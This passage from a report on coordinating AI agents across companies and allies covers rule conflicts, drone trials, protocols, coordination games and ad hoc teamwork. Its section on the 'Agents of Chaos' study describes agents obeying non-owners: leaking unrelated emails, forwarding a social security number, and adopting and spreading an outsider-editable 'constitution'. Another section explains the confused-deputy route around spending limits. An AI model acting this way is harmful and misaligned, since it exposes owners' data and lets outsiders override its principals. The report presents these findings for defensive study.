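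Some rules are local to one device, such as a rule that a vehicle cannot drive itself in high winds. Others are global and apply to everything a partner owns, such as a rule against sharing a face recognition model with any partner whose trust score is too low. The two levels must stay consistent. When an American vehicle moves to a new street and its camera can see pedestrians there, it writes a local rule that it can answer requests about them. It then notifies the other American devices, and the US updates its global rule so that any of them can forward such requests to that vehicle.

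Cunnington and colleagues also give an example of a rule for lending equipment. The owner approves a request if all of these conditions hold:

- its trust in the borrower is at least 0.3
- the device is available
- the risk that an enemy has compromised it is below 40%
- the mission is in a city or in mountains
- the wind is below 30 miles per hour.

The US approves a UK request for an American drone in a city, with a trust score of 0.8 and a 36% risk of compromise, as long as the drone is available and the wind is light. The scenario has 125,000 possible combinations of mission, terrain and weather, too many for people to write a separate rule for each in time.

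The scenario is better as an illustration than as evidence. Cunnington and colleagues generated the data themselves because little real mission data is public. Their published sample also includes a request, made in a desert for a vehicle with a 41% risk of compromise, that was approved despite breaking two of the conditions above. In *Answer Set Grammar for Efficient Generation of Policies in Coalition Environments*, DAIS ITA rated one of its systems for learning such rules at technology readiness level 4, which means it had worked in the laboratory and was ready for its first test in a real environment.

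### When two partners' rules conflict

When partners write their own rules, those rules will sometimes conflict. *FLAP* (Abu Jabal, Bertino and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to find and repair such conflicts. Each rule specifies who is asking, what they want to use, what they want to do with it, and whether the answer is yes or no. Two rules conflict if they overlap on the first three but give different answers.

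In their example, the first rule lets departments 9, 10 and 11 read and write resources 1, 2 and 3. The second forbids departments 9 and 12 from reading resource 1. The rules conflict only when department 9 asks to read resource 1. Dropping either rule would resolve the conflict, but it would also remove permissions or bans that nobody disputes. FLAP instead keeps both rules where they don't overlap and decides the overlap separately.

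| Request | First rule | Second rule | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 9 reads resource 1 | Yes | No | Whichever answer fits more past decisions |
| Department 9 writes to resource 1 | Yes | Not covered | Yes |
| Department 9 reads or writes to resources 2 and 3 | Yes | Not covered | Yes |
| Departments 10 and 11 read or write to any of the three | Yes | Not covered | Yes |
| Department 12 reads resource 1 | Not covered | No | No |

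A repaired rule can conflict with a third rule, so the algorithm repeats the process until no conflicts remain in the group. Abu Jabal and colleagues tested FLAP on artificial project-management data and on roughly 700,000 decisions about access to Amazon's internal systems, but not on the military scenario. FLAP worked best when a partner used the other side's rules while still learning its own, rather than reconciling the two sets afterwards.

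Past decisions are a questionable way to settle the overlap between sovereign partners. They come from the partner adopting the rules, so one partner's past decisions can outweigh the other's ban. A new partner or a new kind of mission may have no relevant history, in which case the partners need to agree beforehand on a default answer and on who can change it.

Conflicts between language-model agents are harder to detect because many of the agents' rules are written in ordinary prose. Developers currently resolve these conflicts by setting fixed priorities, holding a vote among the agents, or asking a language model to decide, according to *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026). None of these methods has a formal guarantee when the rules are of different kinds, such as when an instruction to be helpful to partners conflicts with a strict ban on opening a file.

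### The AUKUS drone trials

Australia, the UK and the US have flown mixed groups of drones under AUKUS, their defence partnership. The trials show how the three countries divided the work, although the governments do not report using generative policies.

In April 2023, at Upavon in England, the partners ran jointly developed AI models on one another's drones during a surveillance mission. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that they exchanged models between aircraft and retrained them in flight. Each country kept its own aircraft. Exchanging models can be easier than exchanging data because, as Verma and colleagues point out, training data may reveal sensitive details about the equipment that collected it.

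The 2024 trial, part of a large American exercise, went further. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace and exchanged data and control, according to the British government's account, *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. A joint team on the ground retrained the models and loaded them onto the drones. The system let a human operator locate and destroy ground targets, although the Australian Department of Defence (2024) describes the strikes as simulated. Each country still designed its own systems.

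In June 2026, soldiers from Australia, the UK and the US tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain for three weeks. A shared command hub passed mission data and sensor readings between them in near real time, and common standards let them swap retrained models quickly. Operators chose the areas to search and the type of mission. The drones then divided up each area, scanned it and sent back images, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics*.

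The partners shared models, data and a command hub but kept their own aircraft, and people decided where to search. All of this comes from official accounts, which give few measurements. The 2026 account reports an increase from two drones to six, but not how often the drones missed or misidentified a target. The 2024 accounts also omit the most interesting part of exchanging control: which country could take over another's drone, on what terms, and whether the owner could take it back. The trials are good evidence that close allies can operate such a team in an exercise, but they don't show how often it fails.

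### Limits on what a software agent may do

Companies face the same questions when they give authority to software agents. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing that authority at every step of a delegation. If the retailer's purchasing agent may spend €20,000 and asks a booking agent to arrange delivery of the chairs, the booking agent might need permission to spend €600 on that shipment, but not access to the whole budget.

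An agent can get around its limits by asking a more powerful agent for help. Suppose the retailer's stock-counting agent has no permission to spend money, but it tells the purchasing agent to order 400 chairs. The purchasing agent takes the message as a legitimate instruction and buys them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Language-model agents are especially prone to it because they are generally not trained to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The purchasing agent should therefore check the retailer's own records just before it pays, to confirm that someone with authority approved the purchase.

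Late checks also matter because permissions change. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

The buyer cannot reverse the deal on its own, and the seller may already have shipped the goods or hired a subcontractor. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents send a structured summary of the terms before they commit, so that their principals can review it while a cancellation window is still open.

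The company should cap an agent's total spending over a week or a month as well as its spending per order. Otherwise, an agent that may spend €10,000 per order could place three orders of €9,000 without breaking its limit. Switching off an agent may not stop the helper agents it started, so the shutdown should reach them too. Each helper should also have an expiry time in case the shutdown signal never arrives.

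### Agents that obey the wrong person

All of these limits depend on the agent knowing whose instructions count. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this with six agents running on the OpenClaw framework, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Each had an owner, but over two weeks twenty researchers could talk to them and try to make them misbehave.

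The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests were not obviously harmful. They listed and moved files, ran commands and disclosed emails. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and asked an agent called Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to give out a social security number when someone asked for it directly, but then forwarded the whole email that contained it.

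An outsider could also change the rules an agent followed. In one case, an outsider who did not own the agent got it to store a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which gave the outsider a way to influence both. In a team from several companies, one compromised agent could give an attacker access to partners the attacker never contacted.

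Two agents did reject an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they confirmed their decision by asking the chat account that was supposedly compromised. They also refused every other proof of identity, so a real owner who had lost access could not have regained control. Owners should therefore set up a separate way to prove their identity in advance.

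Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how often they occur. The software was at an early stage, the agents had unusually broad access, and newer models may be harder to fool. But the researchers argue that part of the problem comes from how language models work. A model receives instructions and ordinary data as one stream of text, and a statement that someone is the owner is just more text in that stream. The agents in the study tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.

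The safest response is to enforce authority outside the model. An email system can refuse to release messages to anyone but the owner, whatever the agent has agreed to. Verifying identities also helps, but a genuine supplier can still send an invoice that contains hidden instructions. An agent in a mixed team also can't ignore everyone except its principal. The carrier's agent needs to be able to ask the retailer's agent for a delivery address, but should not be able to raise the retailer's spending limit. Each company therefore needs a list of what each partner may request, like the lending rules in the DAIS ITA scenario.

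### One commander or several

A single commander can settle conflicting orders immediately, withdraw any agent's authority and stop the whole team. It can also impose the best grouping. If the city owned all three delivery fleets, it could pair A with B and leave C on its own without negotiating, whereas separate companies would accept that arrangement only with a stable division of the earnings. In an emergency, waiting for several owners to agree may do more harm than an imperfect order.

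On the other hand, an attacker who takes over the only commander controls every agent, and a mistaken order reaches all of them. The commander may also favour its own side. Divided authority limits this damage and lets each owner respect obligations that its partners don't share. A country whose laws forbid a certain kind of strike can keep its drones out of such strikes without needing its allies to agree. Owners also tend to know more about their own agents, and the agents may have to keep working when they lose contact with the commander. With divided authority, however, owners can block one another, and nobody may be able to stop every agent at once.

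These arguments apply to different decisions, so a team does not have to choose one system for all of them. One commander can assign the tasks while each owner sets limits for its own agents and keeps the power to withdraw them. In the chair order, the retailer could set the delivery date for everyone, while the supplier still controls its prices and the carrier still controls its trucks. The DAIS ITA partners lend equipment in roughly this way. The borrower directs the mission, but the owner decides whether a device may take part.

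It is difficult to decide what an agent should do when the commander orders something its owner's rules forbid. Following the owner's ban is sensible when doing nothing is safe. If the supplier's agent refuses an order for chairs, the worst outcome is a lost sale. But if a truck in a military convoy stops because its owner has withdrawn permission, it may block the road and leave the other vehicles exposed. For tasks like this, the owners should agree beforehand on how an agent leaves, for example by driving to the next safe stop and handing over its cargo. They also need to agree on who may order a pause, because even a safety lead inside the team can stop another company's agent only with that company's authorization.

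## Giving agents shared meanings and conventions

Even when the owners have settled their goals, the payments and who may command each agent, the agents can still fail if they read the same message differently. Two experiments with language models show how this happens even when both agents want the same result. In one, the agents talk freely while they solve a maze. In the other, they can communicate only through a light that is either on or off, unless they pay for a clearer signal.

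### Solving a maze with half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on mazes drawn as a six-by-six grid of symbols. Two agents each got a copy of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move before making it and had up to 50 turns. They got no instructions about how to write their messages, apart from a code word to announce that they had finished. Another model then read each conversation and extracted the agreed route for scoring.

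A score of 1 means the agents reached the goal, and a lower score shows how far they got. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. The score is negative if they end up further away than they started.

To separate skill at mazes from skill at cooperation, Davidson and colleagues also gave the mazes to single agents. With the full map, half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did clearly worse when they had to combine two half-maps on their own. Almost all of them did worse when they had to cooperate with a copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, could solve mazes alone, but two copies together reached the goal only about 1% of the time and averaged 0.39.

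The table shows the average scores for four models from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The row gives the model that spoke first.

| First speaker | With Grok 3 mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

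Pairing models from different developers did not always lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with each of the other three models than with a copy of itself. Two copies sometimes kept confirming the last move instead of proposing the next one, and sometimes they split up to explore separately, which the scoring software could not follow. But two weak models could do worse together than each did with its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with itself and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39, but as a pair they scored 0.32 or 0.28, depending on which spoke first.

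The scores are out of date. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, scored 0.99 with a copy of itself, and its few failures came from the scoring software. The mistakes the study found are still useful to know about, because a capable agent can make them too if nobody has settled what the terms mean.

In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 described squares by their coordinates, but one put the row first and the other put the column first, and neither said so. As a result, a square that one agent called open was a wall to the other. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) did not reveal the problem, because those coordinates mean the same squares in either order.

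### Why the first message matters

Scores depended heavily on which model spoke first. Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 together scored 0.82 when Grok opened the conversation but 0.66 when GPT-4.1 did. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, scored 0.77 with GPT-4.1 mini when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

The opening messages may explain why. o3 defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position, asked for the missing squares and proposed what to do next, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only the symbols on the map. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly copied its style. o3 still proposed coordinates, but it no longer tried to piece together the whole map and planned only a short way ahead.

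Davidson and colleagues turned this into a technique they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a cheaper one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models. o3 had seen only half the map at that point, so it could not have passed on a solution. The longer the weaker models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped. A company with a limited budget might therefore use its best model when the agents settle their terms, instead of saving it for when a deal goes wrong.

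Grounding is the process of making sure that both sides understand something in the same way. In conversations from 53 pairings, Davidson and colleagues scored how far the agents had agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. Pairings with higher grounding scores did better in the maze, with a correlation of 0.69. Planning more than three moves ahead helped only if the agents had established this shared understanding.

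That correlation does not prove that grounding caused the better results, although the analysis allowed for differences in model strength. The relay experiment is stronger evidence because it varied who wrote the opening. The study's instructions also told agents that they were playing against the clock and should hurry, which may have discouraged them from agreeing on terms first.

### Cat and Dog

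Agents cannot always talk before they act. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) studies this problem with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to name the animal. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, give up some reward to remove the wall, or end the game. Both players receive the same reward.

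| What Alice does | What Bob does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Removes the wall, at a cost of 5 | Names the animal he can now see | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Uses the light, on or off | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light, on or off | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light, on or off | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

If the players had agreed beforehand that "on" means cat, they would earn 10 every time. Agreeing that "on" means dog would work equally well. Without an agreement, Bob has some chance p of reading the light as Alice intends. If he guesses, signalling earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Removing the wall earns a sure 5, so signalling is better only if p exceeds 75%.

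The rules don't favour either meaning, so between strangers p is about 50% and signalling earns nothing on average. Alice should therefore remove the wall. If she uses the light anyway, Bob should guess only if he thinks his chance of reading it correctly is above 52.5%, because declining earns him 0.5.

### Two "natural" answers

Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself. In one game it played Alice while GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either meaning and considered taking the safe 5. It then signalled anyway, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 treated the light as a warning and concluded that the "natural convention" was that "on" meant dog, so the pair lost 10.

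Several other models used the light in a way that carried no information. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned it on no matter which animal they saw. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy.

Small changes in wording also affected the models' choices, even though the rewards stayed the same. Some models acted differently when Hayler and colleagues translated the game into German or, in another version, replaced "on" and "off" with red and blue lights. Alphabetical order is also an unreliable convention, because translation can reverse it. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

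Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made results worse, although it should have helped if the copies shared a habit. With this information, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It otherwise turned the light on regardless of the animal, as if the copies had a convention when they had none.

### Nine games and newer models

Hayler and colleagues tested agents on nine small coordination problems. The problems include a narrow tunnel where one of two agents must give way, a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, and a ten-round signalling game. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each played with copies of themselves and had high failure rates in seven of the nine. In Cat and Dog, Grok failed 53% of the time and GPT-5.2 failed 9%.

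Most of the results across developers come from a different kind of agent, a program written by a model that can play both roles, Alice and Bob. The experimenters pair one model's Alice with another model's Bob. Programs by five developers' models averaged 9.8 in Cat and Dog in self-play, where one program played both roles, but −0.5 in cross-play, where the two roles came from different developers' models.

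Agents can sometimes take a convention from the wording of a task. In a small card game, programs had to match cards numbered 1 and 2 with actions called A and C. Most independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, and they averaged 9.5 out of 10 across developers. But models may differ in which choice they find obvious. In a game where both agents had to pick the same lever, one lever gave a slightly higher reward and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

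Newer models and longer reasoning had mixed effects. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, and Grok 4.5 went from 26% to 49%. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average reward from 3.2 to 0.9, because the model became more likely to invent a shared convention. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor. As Alice, it scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games with four different partners, and that score requires removing the wall.

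A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better partner for an unfamiliar agent. The games are deliberately simple, and in most of them agents cannot simply ask what a signal means. Hayler and colleagues consider success in them necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination.

### A shared text of general principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles and add it to their agents' instructions. They call this text a coordination-friendly definition. It helps agents recognise when they are relying on a convention that their partner may not share, but it does not specify what a light means in any particular game.

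The hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. It suggests checking whether a different but equivalent signal would work just as well, and whether the two agents could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, the light fails because its two meanings are interchangeable, while removing the wall passes because it lets Bob see the animal.

Hayler and colleagues also used an automated search to find a version of the text. GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote the text, while Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs to play two of the games. A critic revised the programs to comply with each version of the text. Programs from separate runs then played each other, and the search used their scores to choose which versions to develop further. The resulting text is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible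 readings and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

With the hand-written text, the agents solved Cat and Dog. All 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every game. Without it they averaged 3.3, and with examples of good coordination from other games they averaged 4.3. Each pairing played only five games, so the smaller of these differences may be due to chance.

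It helped less elsewhere. The table gives the average scores of the programs written by five developers' models. In the tunnel game, each turn subtracts one point, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Game | One program plays both roles | Different developers | Different developers, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ten-round signalling | 96.3 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
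| Cards 1 and 2, actions A and C | 9.9 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −21.8 | −16.0 |

The improvements in the signalling and tunnel games are too uncertain to rely on. In the card game, the text did harm by making the programs abandon a convention that worked.

Agents that chose each move separately while playing with copies of themselves benefited more from the text. With it, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2 in five. But the text also made them too cautious. In the ten-round game, revealing the answer every time earns 50 points, while agents that work out a convention as they play can earn up to 100. Grok averaged 96 without the text and exactly 50 with it. At the bridge, its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each copy waited for the other to go first.

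The automatically found text worked better than the hand-written text for Grok 4.1 Fast, and it modestly improved results for some other models. Neither version improved scores in a simplified form of Hanabi, a card game in which players give one another limited hints.

Hayler and colleagues would rather agents be too cautious than rely on arbitrary conventions. That makes sense when strangers meet once and a mistake is expensive. Companies that trade every day would lose money by always choosing the safe option, so they are better off agreeing on a convention. Developers can also train agents to adapt to unfamiliar partners, but agreeing in advance is cheaper when the companies already know each other.

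A developer can gain from adopting the text even if no other developer does. If Alice removes the wall, Bob can name the animal whether or not his developer has heard of the principles. This would not help in the tunnel, where both agents might give way to each other.

### Common formats for messages

Companies can avoid much of this guesswork because their agents can exchange messages. The software industry has so far concentrated on the format of those messages, and two standards are now widely used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. The sales agent might use A2A to ask the routing agent for a delivery, and the routing agent might use MCP to look up free trucks in the carrier's database.

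Google launched A2A in April 2025 as what its *A year of open collaboration* (2026) calls a "common language". The first stable version came out in March 2026, and in August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body hosted by the Linux Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, including direct competitors. Huawei uses it to let its phone assistant, Celia, pass tasks to agents inside apps, and Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping. These figures come from the standard's promoters, and they show that many companies have adopted the format but not that their agents understand each other.

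A2A standardises four objects, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains. In the chair order, they would work as follows:

- The carrier publishes an agent card, which describes what its routing agent can do and how to reach it.
- The sales agent opens a task for the delivery.
- The two agents exchange messages about the task.
- The routing agent returns an artifact, such as a booking confirmation.

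Neither agent sees the other's model, memory, tools or plans. This lets competitors work together without exposing their systems, but it also prevents the sales agent from checking how the routing agent has interpreted a message.

MCP's largest revision so far appeared on 28 July 2026. Servers no longer have to track sessions, because every request carries its protocol version and the sender's identity and capabilities (Agentic AI Foundation, *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*). The new rules also require at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*).

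Stating the version matters because the receiver otherwise has to assume one. In A2A, a request without a version label counts as version 0.3, not the latest one. An agent that supports only version 1.0 therefore returns an error, which is better than guessing.

Shared software projects can use a simpler option, AGENTS.md, another of the foundation's standards, which lets a project give AI agents its conventions and working instructions. Davidson and colleagues point out that coding agents may each see only some of a project's files, like the agents with half a maze. They then need to agree on folders, coding conventions and package versions, which the project can settle in advance with a common set of instructions.

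### One valid message, two deadlines

Suppose the retailer wants its chairs on Friday 8 May, and the journey from the factory takes two days. The sales agent sends the routing agent an A2A message with the field "deadline: 2026-05-06". Putting the year first avoids the earlier confusion between 4 May and 5 April. The message is valid, but the two agents interpret "deadline" differently.

| | Sales agent's reading | Routing agent's reading |
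|---|---|---|
| What must happen by 6 May | The chairs leave the factory | The chairs reach the retailer |
| Truck collects the chairs | Wednesday 6 May | Monday 4 May |
| Chairs arrive | Friday 8 May | Wednesday 6 May |

The truck arrives on Monday, but nothing is packed, so it leaves empty. If the next free truck is on Saturday, the chairs reach the retailer on Monday 11 May, three days late. No software reports an error, because no agent broke the protocol.

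A2A cannot catch this. A message may contain text, a file, a link or "arbitrary structured data", according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for the format, so the companies have to decide for themselves what the data means. The agent card also helps little, since the same reference calls an agent's skills "largely a descriptive concept".

The companies can reduce the risk by agreeing on a schema and a shared vocabulary in addition to the protocol. The schema specifies which fields a message must contain and what type of value each one holds. The vocabulary defines what the fields mean.

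| Agreement | What it could specify for the chairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | How to send the message and follow the task | The content can mean anything |
| Schema | "Deadline" is required and must be a date | The agents may have different events in mind |
| Vocabulary | "Deliver by" means unloaded at the retailer's dock by 17:00 local time | An agent may ignore or misapply the definition |
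| Confirmation | Each agent restates the dates and places before committing | An agent may lie, or the plan may change later |

A good definition covers the event, the place, the unit and the time zone. The vocabulary also needs version numbers. If the carrier changes "deliver by" from local time to universal time without a new version number, old messages stay valid but change meaning. A notice period like MCP's would give partners time to adjust.

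A2A could support such a vocabulary through an extension to the protocol. An agent card can list extensions and mark any of them as required, in which case the other agent must understand and comply with it. The carrier could require an extension that defines its delivery terms. This would give the sales agent the definitions that apply, but would not guarantee that the agent's model uses them correctly.

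Connecting a new agent can now be so easy that developers don't think to check whether it uses terms the same way. Microsoft (2026) advertises that developers can replace a local agent with a remote A2A agent without changing the code that calls it. The new agent may interpret "deadline" differently from the old one, but the developer has no reason to look for the difference because the code still works unchanged.

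### Confirming terms before commitment

The reasoning in Cat and Dog also shows when an agent should stop and ask. The average loss from guessing is the chance of a misreading multiplied by the loss it would cause, and asking is worthwhile if it loses less than that. In the game, a misreading turns +10 into −10, a difference of 20, and removing the wall lowers the score by 5. Alice should therefore remove the wall whenever the chance of a misreading is above a quarter.

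Messages between software agents are far cheaper. If a wasted truck journey costs €400 and another exchange of messages costs €1, the sales agent should ask unless the chance of a misreading is below 1 in 400, and few companies could be that confident about a new partner.

A2A allows for such questions. The routing agent can mark a task as requiring input, which pauses the task until the sales agent replies. The agents could also check the terms in the structured summary that Reid and colleagues recommend exchanging before a deal becomes binding.

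Repeating a word does little to show that two agents mean the same thing by it. If the routing agent replies "deadline 6 May confirmed", each agent will still believe its own version of the deadline. The routing agent should instead say that it will collect the chairs on Monday 4 May and unload them at the retailer's dock on Wednesday 6 May. The sales agent can then see that the collection is two days too early.

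The confirmation also needs an example that means something different under each possible reading. The two Grok agents could have kept agreeing on (1,1) and (5,5) without discovering their mistake. Similarly, 05/05 means 5 May whether the day or the month comes first, but a delivery date of 25 May would reveal the difference at once because there is no twenty-fifth month.

Too much confirmation also causes problems. The copies of Claude Sonnet 4, for example, kept agreeing on a move they had already made. Agents should confirm prices, quantities, dates and places before committing to them, but they don't need to confirm every greeting or progress update. Once both sides have confirmed a term, they should reopen it only if something has changed.

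Confirmation is less reliable when the companies' interests conflict. A supplier that is running late might benefit from leaving "deadline" vague and choosing the convenient meaning afterwards. The contract should specify which definition applies if the agents disagree. It can also require the company that wrote an unclear term to pay for the misunderstanding, which gives that company a reason to be precise.

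### Fixed protocols or free language

Davidson and colleagues doubt that fixed protocols will be enough. Nobody can define a message in advance for every situation agents will meet, or force agents with many different owners to use the same protocol. They therefore expect that agents will need to be able to work out a common language as they go.

The history of agent languages partly supports this view. In the 1990s, researchers designed formal languages for software agents, including KQML, which was meant to give all agents a common grammar and set of meanings. The later FIPA standards tied their terms to an external catalogue of concepts, but they assumed that agents would cooperate and tell the truth. In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh observed that agents from different vendors still could not communicate with each other.

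The objection about enforcement is weaker for A2A, because competing companies have adopted it voluntarily and a platform can refuse messages that do not comply. A2A is also easier to adopt than the older languages because it does not prescribe the content of messages, but this leaves the problem of meaning unsolved.

If agents send orders in fixed fields rather than free language, ordinary software can reject an order with no quantity before any model reads it, and people can follow the logs more easily if something goes wrong. But a fixed form may have no place for an unexpected problem. If a bridge closes and only 250 of the 400 chairs can arrive on Friday, the agents need to discuss whether the retailer would accept part of the order, use another dock or wait.

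The two approaches work best together. Agents can discuss a problem in ordinary language, but they should record any resulting commitment in defined fields, for example 250 chairs on Friday and 150 on Monday. Both agents then confirm those fields, and the informal discussion is not binding.

In the singular and federated tiers, companies can agree on a vocabulary just as they agree on a message format. In the open tier, an agent working with a stranger may have only a common message format and whatever the two can confirm in conversation. It should start by defining its terms, as o3 did in the maze, and should not commit substantial resources until its partner has described the same plan in its own words.

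## Building an agent that adapts to partners it has never met

Companies that know each other can agree on conventions before their agents meet. A warehouse robot working beside a machine from a developer unknown to its own has no agreed conventions to follow, so it has to work out how to be useful from the other machine's behaviour. Research on this problem, known as ad hoc teamwork, mostly uses robots and simple games.

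### One agent and a pool of unknown teammates

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged AI researchers to build an agent that adapts to partners it has never met. They compared the problem to the one strangers in a park face when they run to help an injured cyclist. The strangers all want the cyclist to recover, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not share a language.

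The developer controls one agent. That agent follows a policy π, a rule that picks each action from what the agent has observed so far. Its teammates follow policies q, which the developer neither knows nor controls. Each combination has an average team score, J(π, q), and the developer looks for the policy that does best across the whole pool Q of possible teammates:

maximise the average of J(π, q) over teammates q drawn from Q

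If the agent knew q, it could play the best response, the policy with the highest J(π, q) for that teammate. Stone and colleagues also require teammates to be competent, meaning that for every task, each teammate must belong to at least one possible team that reaches a minimum score.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem: the agents cannot coordinate beforehand, the developer cannot change the teammates, and everyone shares a common objective. Teammates may also have their own goals, such as a footballer earning a bonus for scoring, as long as these don't conflict with the common one.

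The first assumption is often too pessimistic for companies, which can exchange definitions and sign contracts. The third is too optimistic because the retailer and the supplier in the chair order have separate payoffs, so there is no single score J to maximise, and a partner that could help may not want to. In the forecast-sharing arrangement, two agents that had both learned perfect best responses would both defect, leaving their firms worse off than if they had cooperated.

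### Inferring the partner's type

The oldest approach gives the agent a list of partner types and lets it infer its partner's type. Suppose the warehouse robot's developer knows of two types. A fetcher mostly brings items from the shelves, and a packer mostly puts them into boxes. At each step, a fetcher heads for the shelves with probability 0.8 and a packer with probability 0.3. The robot starts with no idea which type its partner is, then sees it head for the shelves twice.

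| | Fetcher | Packer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of two moves to the shelves | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| The two multiplied | 0.32 | 0.045 |
| New probability | 0.32 / 0.365 = 0.88 | 0.045 / 0.365 = 0.12 |

This is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each type by the chance that this type would have acted as observed, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The robot then picks its own job. Suppose the pair finishes ten parcels an hour when the robots do different jobs and two when they do the same one. The pair will then average about 9 parcels an hour if the robot packs and about 3 if it fetches, so it should pack while continuing to watch its partner.

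Developers can get the teammate types from experts, from recorded behaviour or by training agents. Mirsky and colleagues mention one project that drew its types from students' answers to an assignment. An agent can choose its actions by simulating how each type would react to a plan, or by selecting from a library of ready-made policies. Simulation works better with new mixtures of teammates because it treats each teammate separately, while ready-made policies work better in large or continuous environments.

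Type inference can go badly wrong when the partner fits none of the types. Suppose the partner divides its time equally and heads for the shelves in 20 of its first 40 moves. Neither description fits well, but the packer's fits slightly better, and that small advantage compounds over the 40 moves until the robot puts the probability of a packer above 99%. A high probability means only that one type on the list explains the behaviour much better than the others.

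### Estimating what a partner can do

A robot that never carries heavy boxes may be unable to lift them, or it may be leaving them to others. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) try to identify the partner's abilities because these stay the same from one task to the next. Their method tests possible sets of abilities by planning how a team with each set would do the task and comparing the plan with what happened. It keeps the sets whose plans match closely and infers that the partner has any ability that appears in more than half of them.

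The first test used a simulated household with 20 possible abilities, which allow about a million combinations. After five tasks, the estimates were almost free of errors. At first, the simulated human had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions. That share fell below 30% for a fairly capable human and below 5% for one with few abilities.

In a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes, the method still identified about eight in ten of the partner's abilities correctly and assigned the partner fewer jobs it couldn't do. But for two of the three kinds of partner, the share of corrected actions hardly changed. There are many good ways to make a salad, so knowing that a partner can chop is not enough to predict whether it will chop next.

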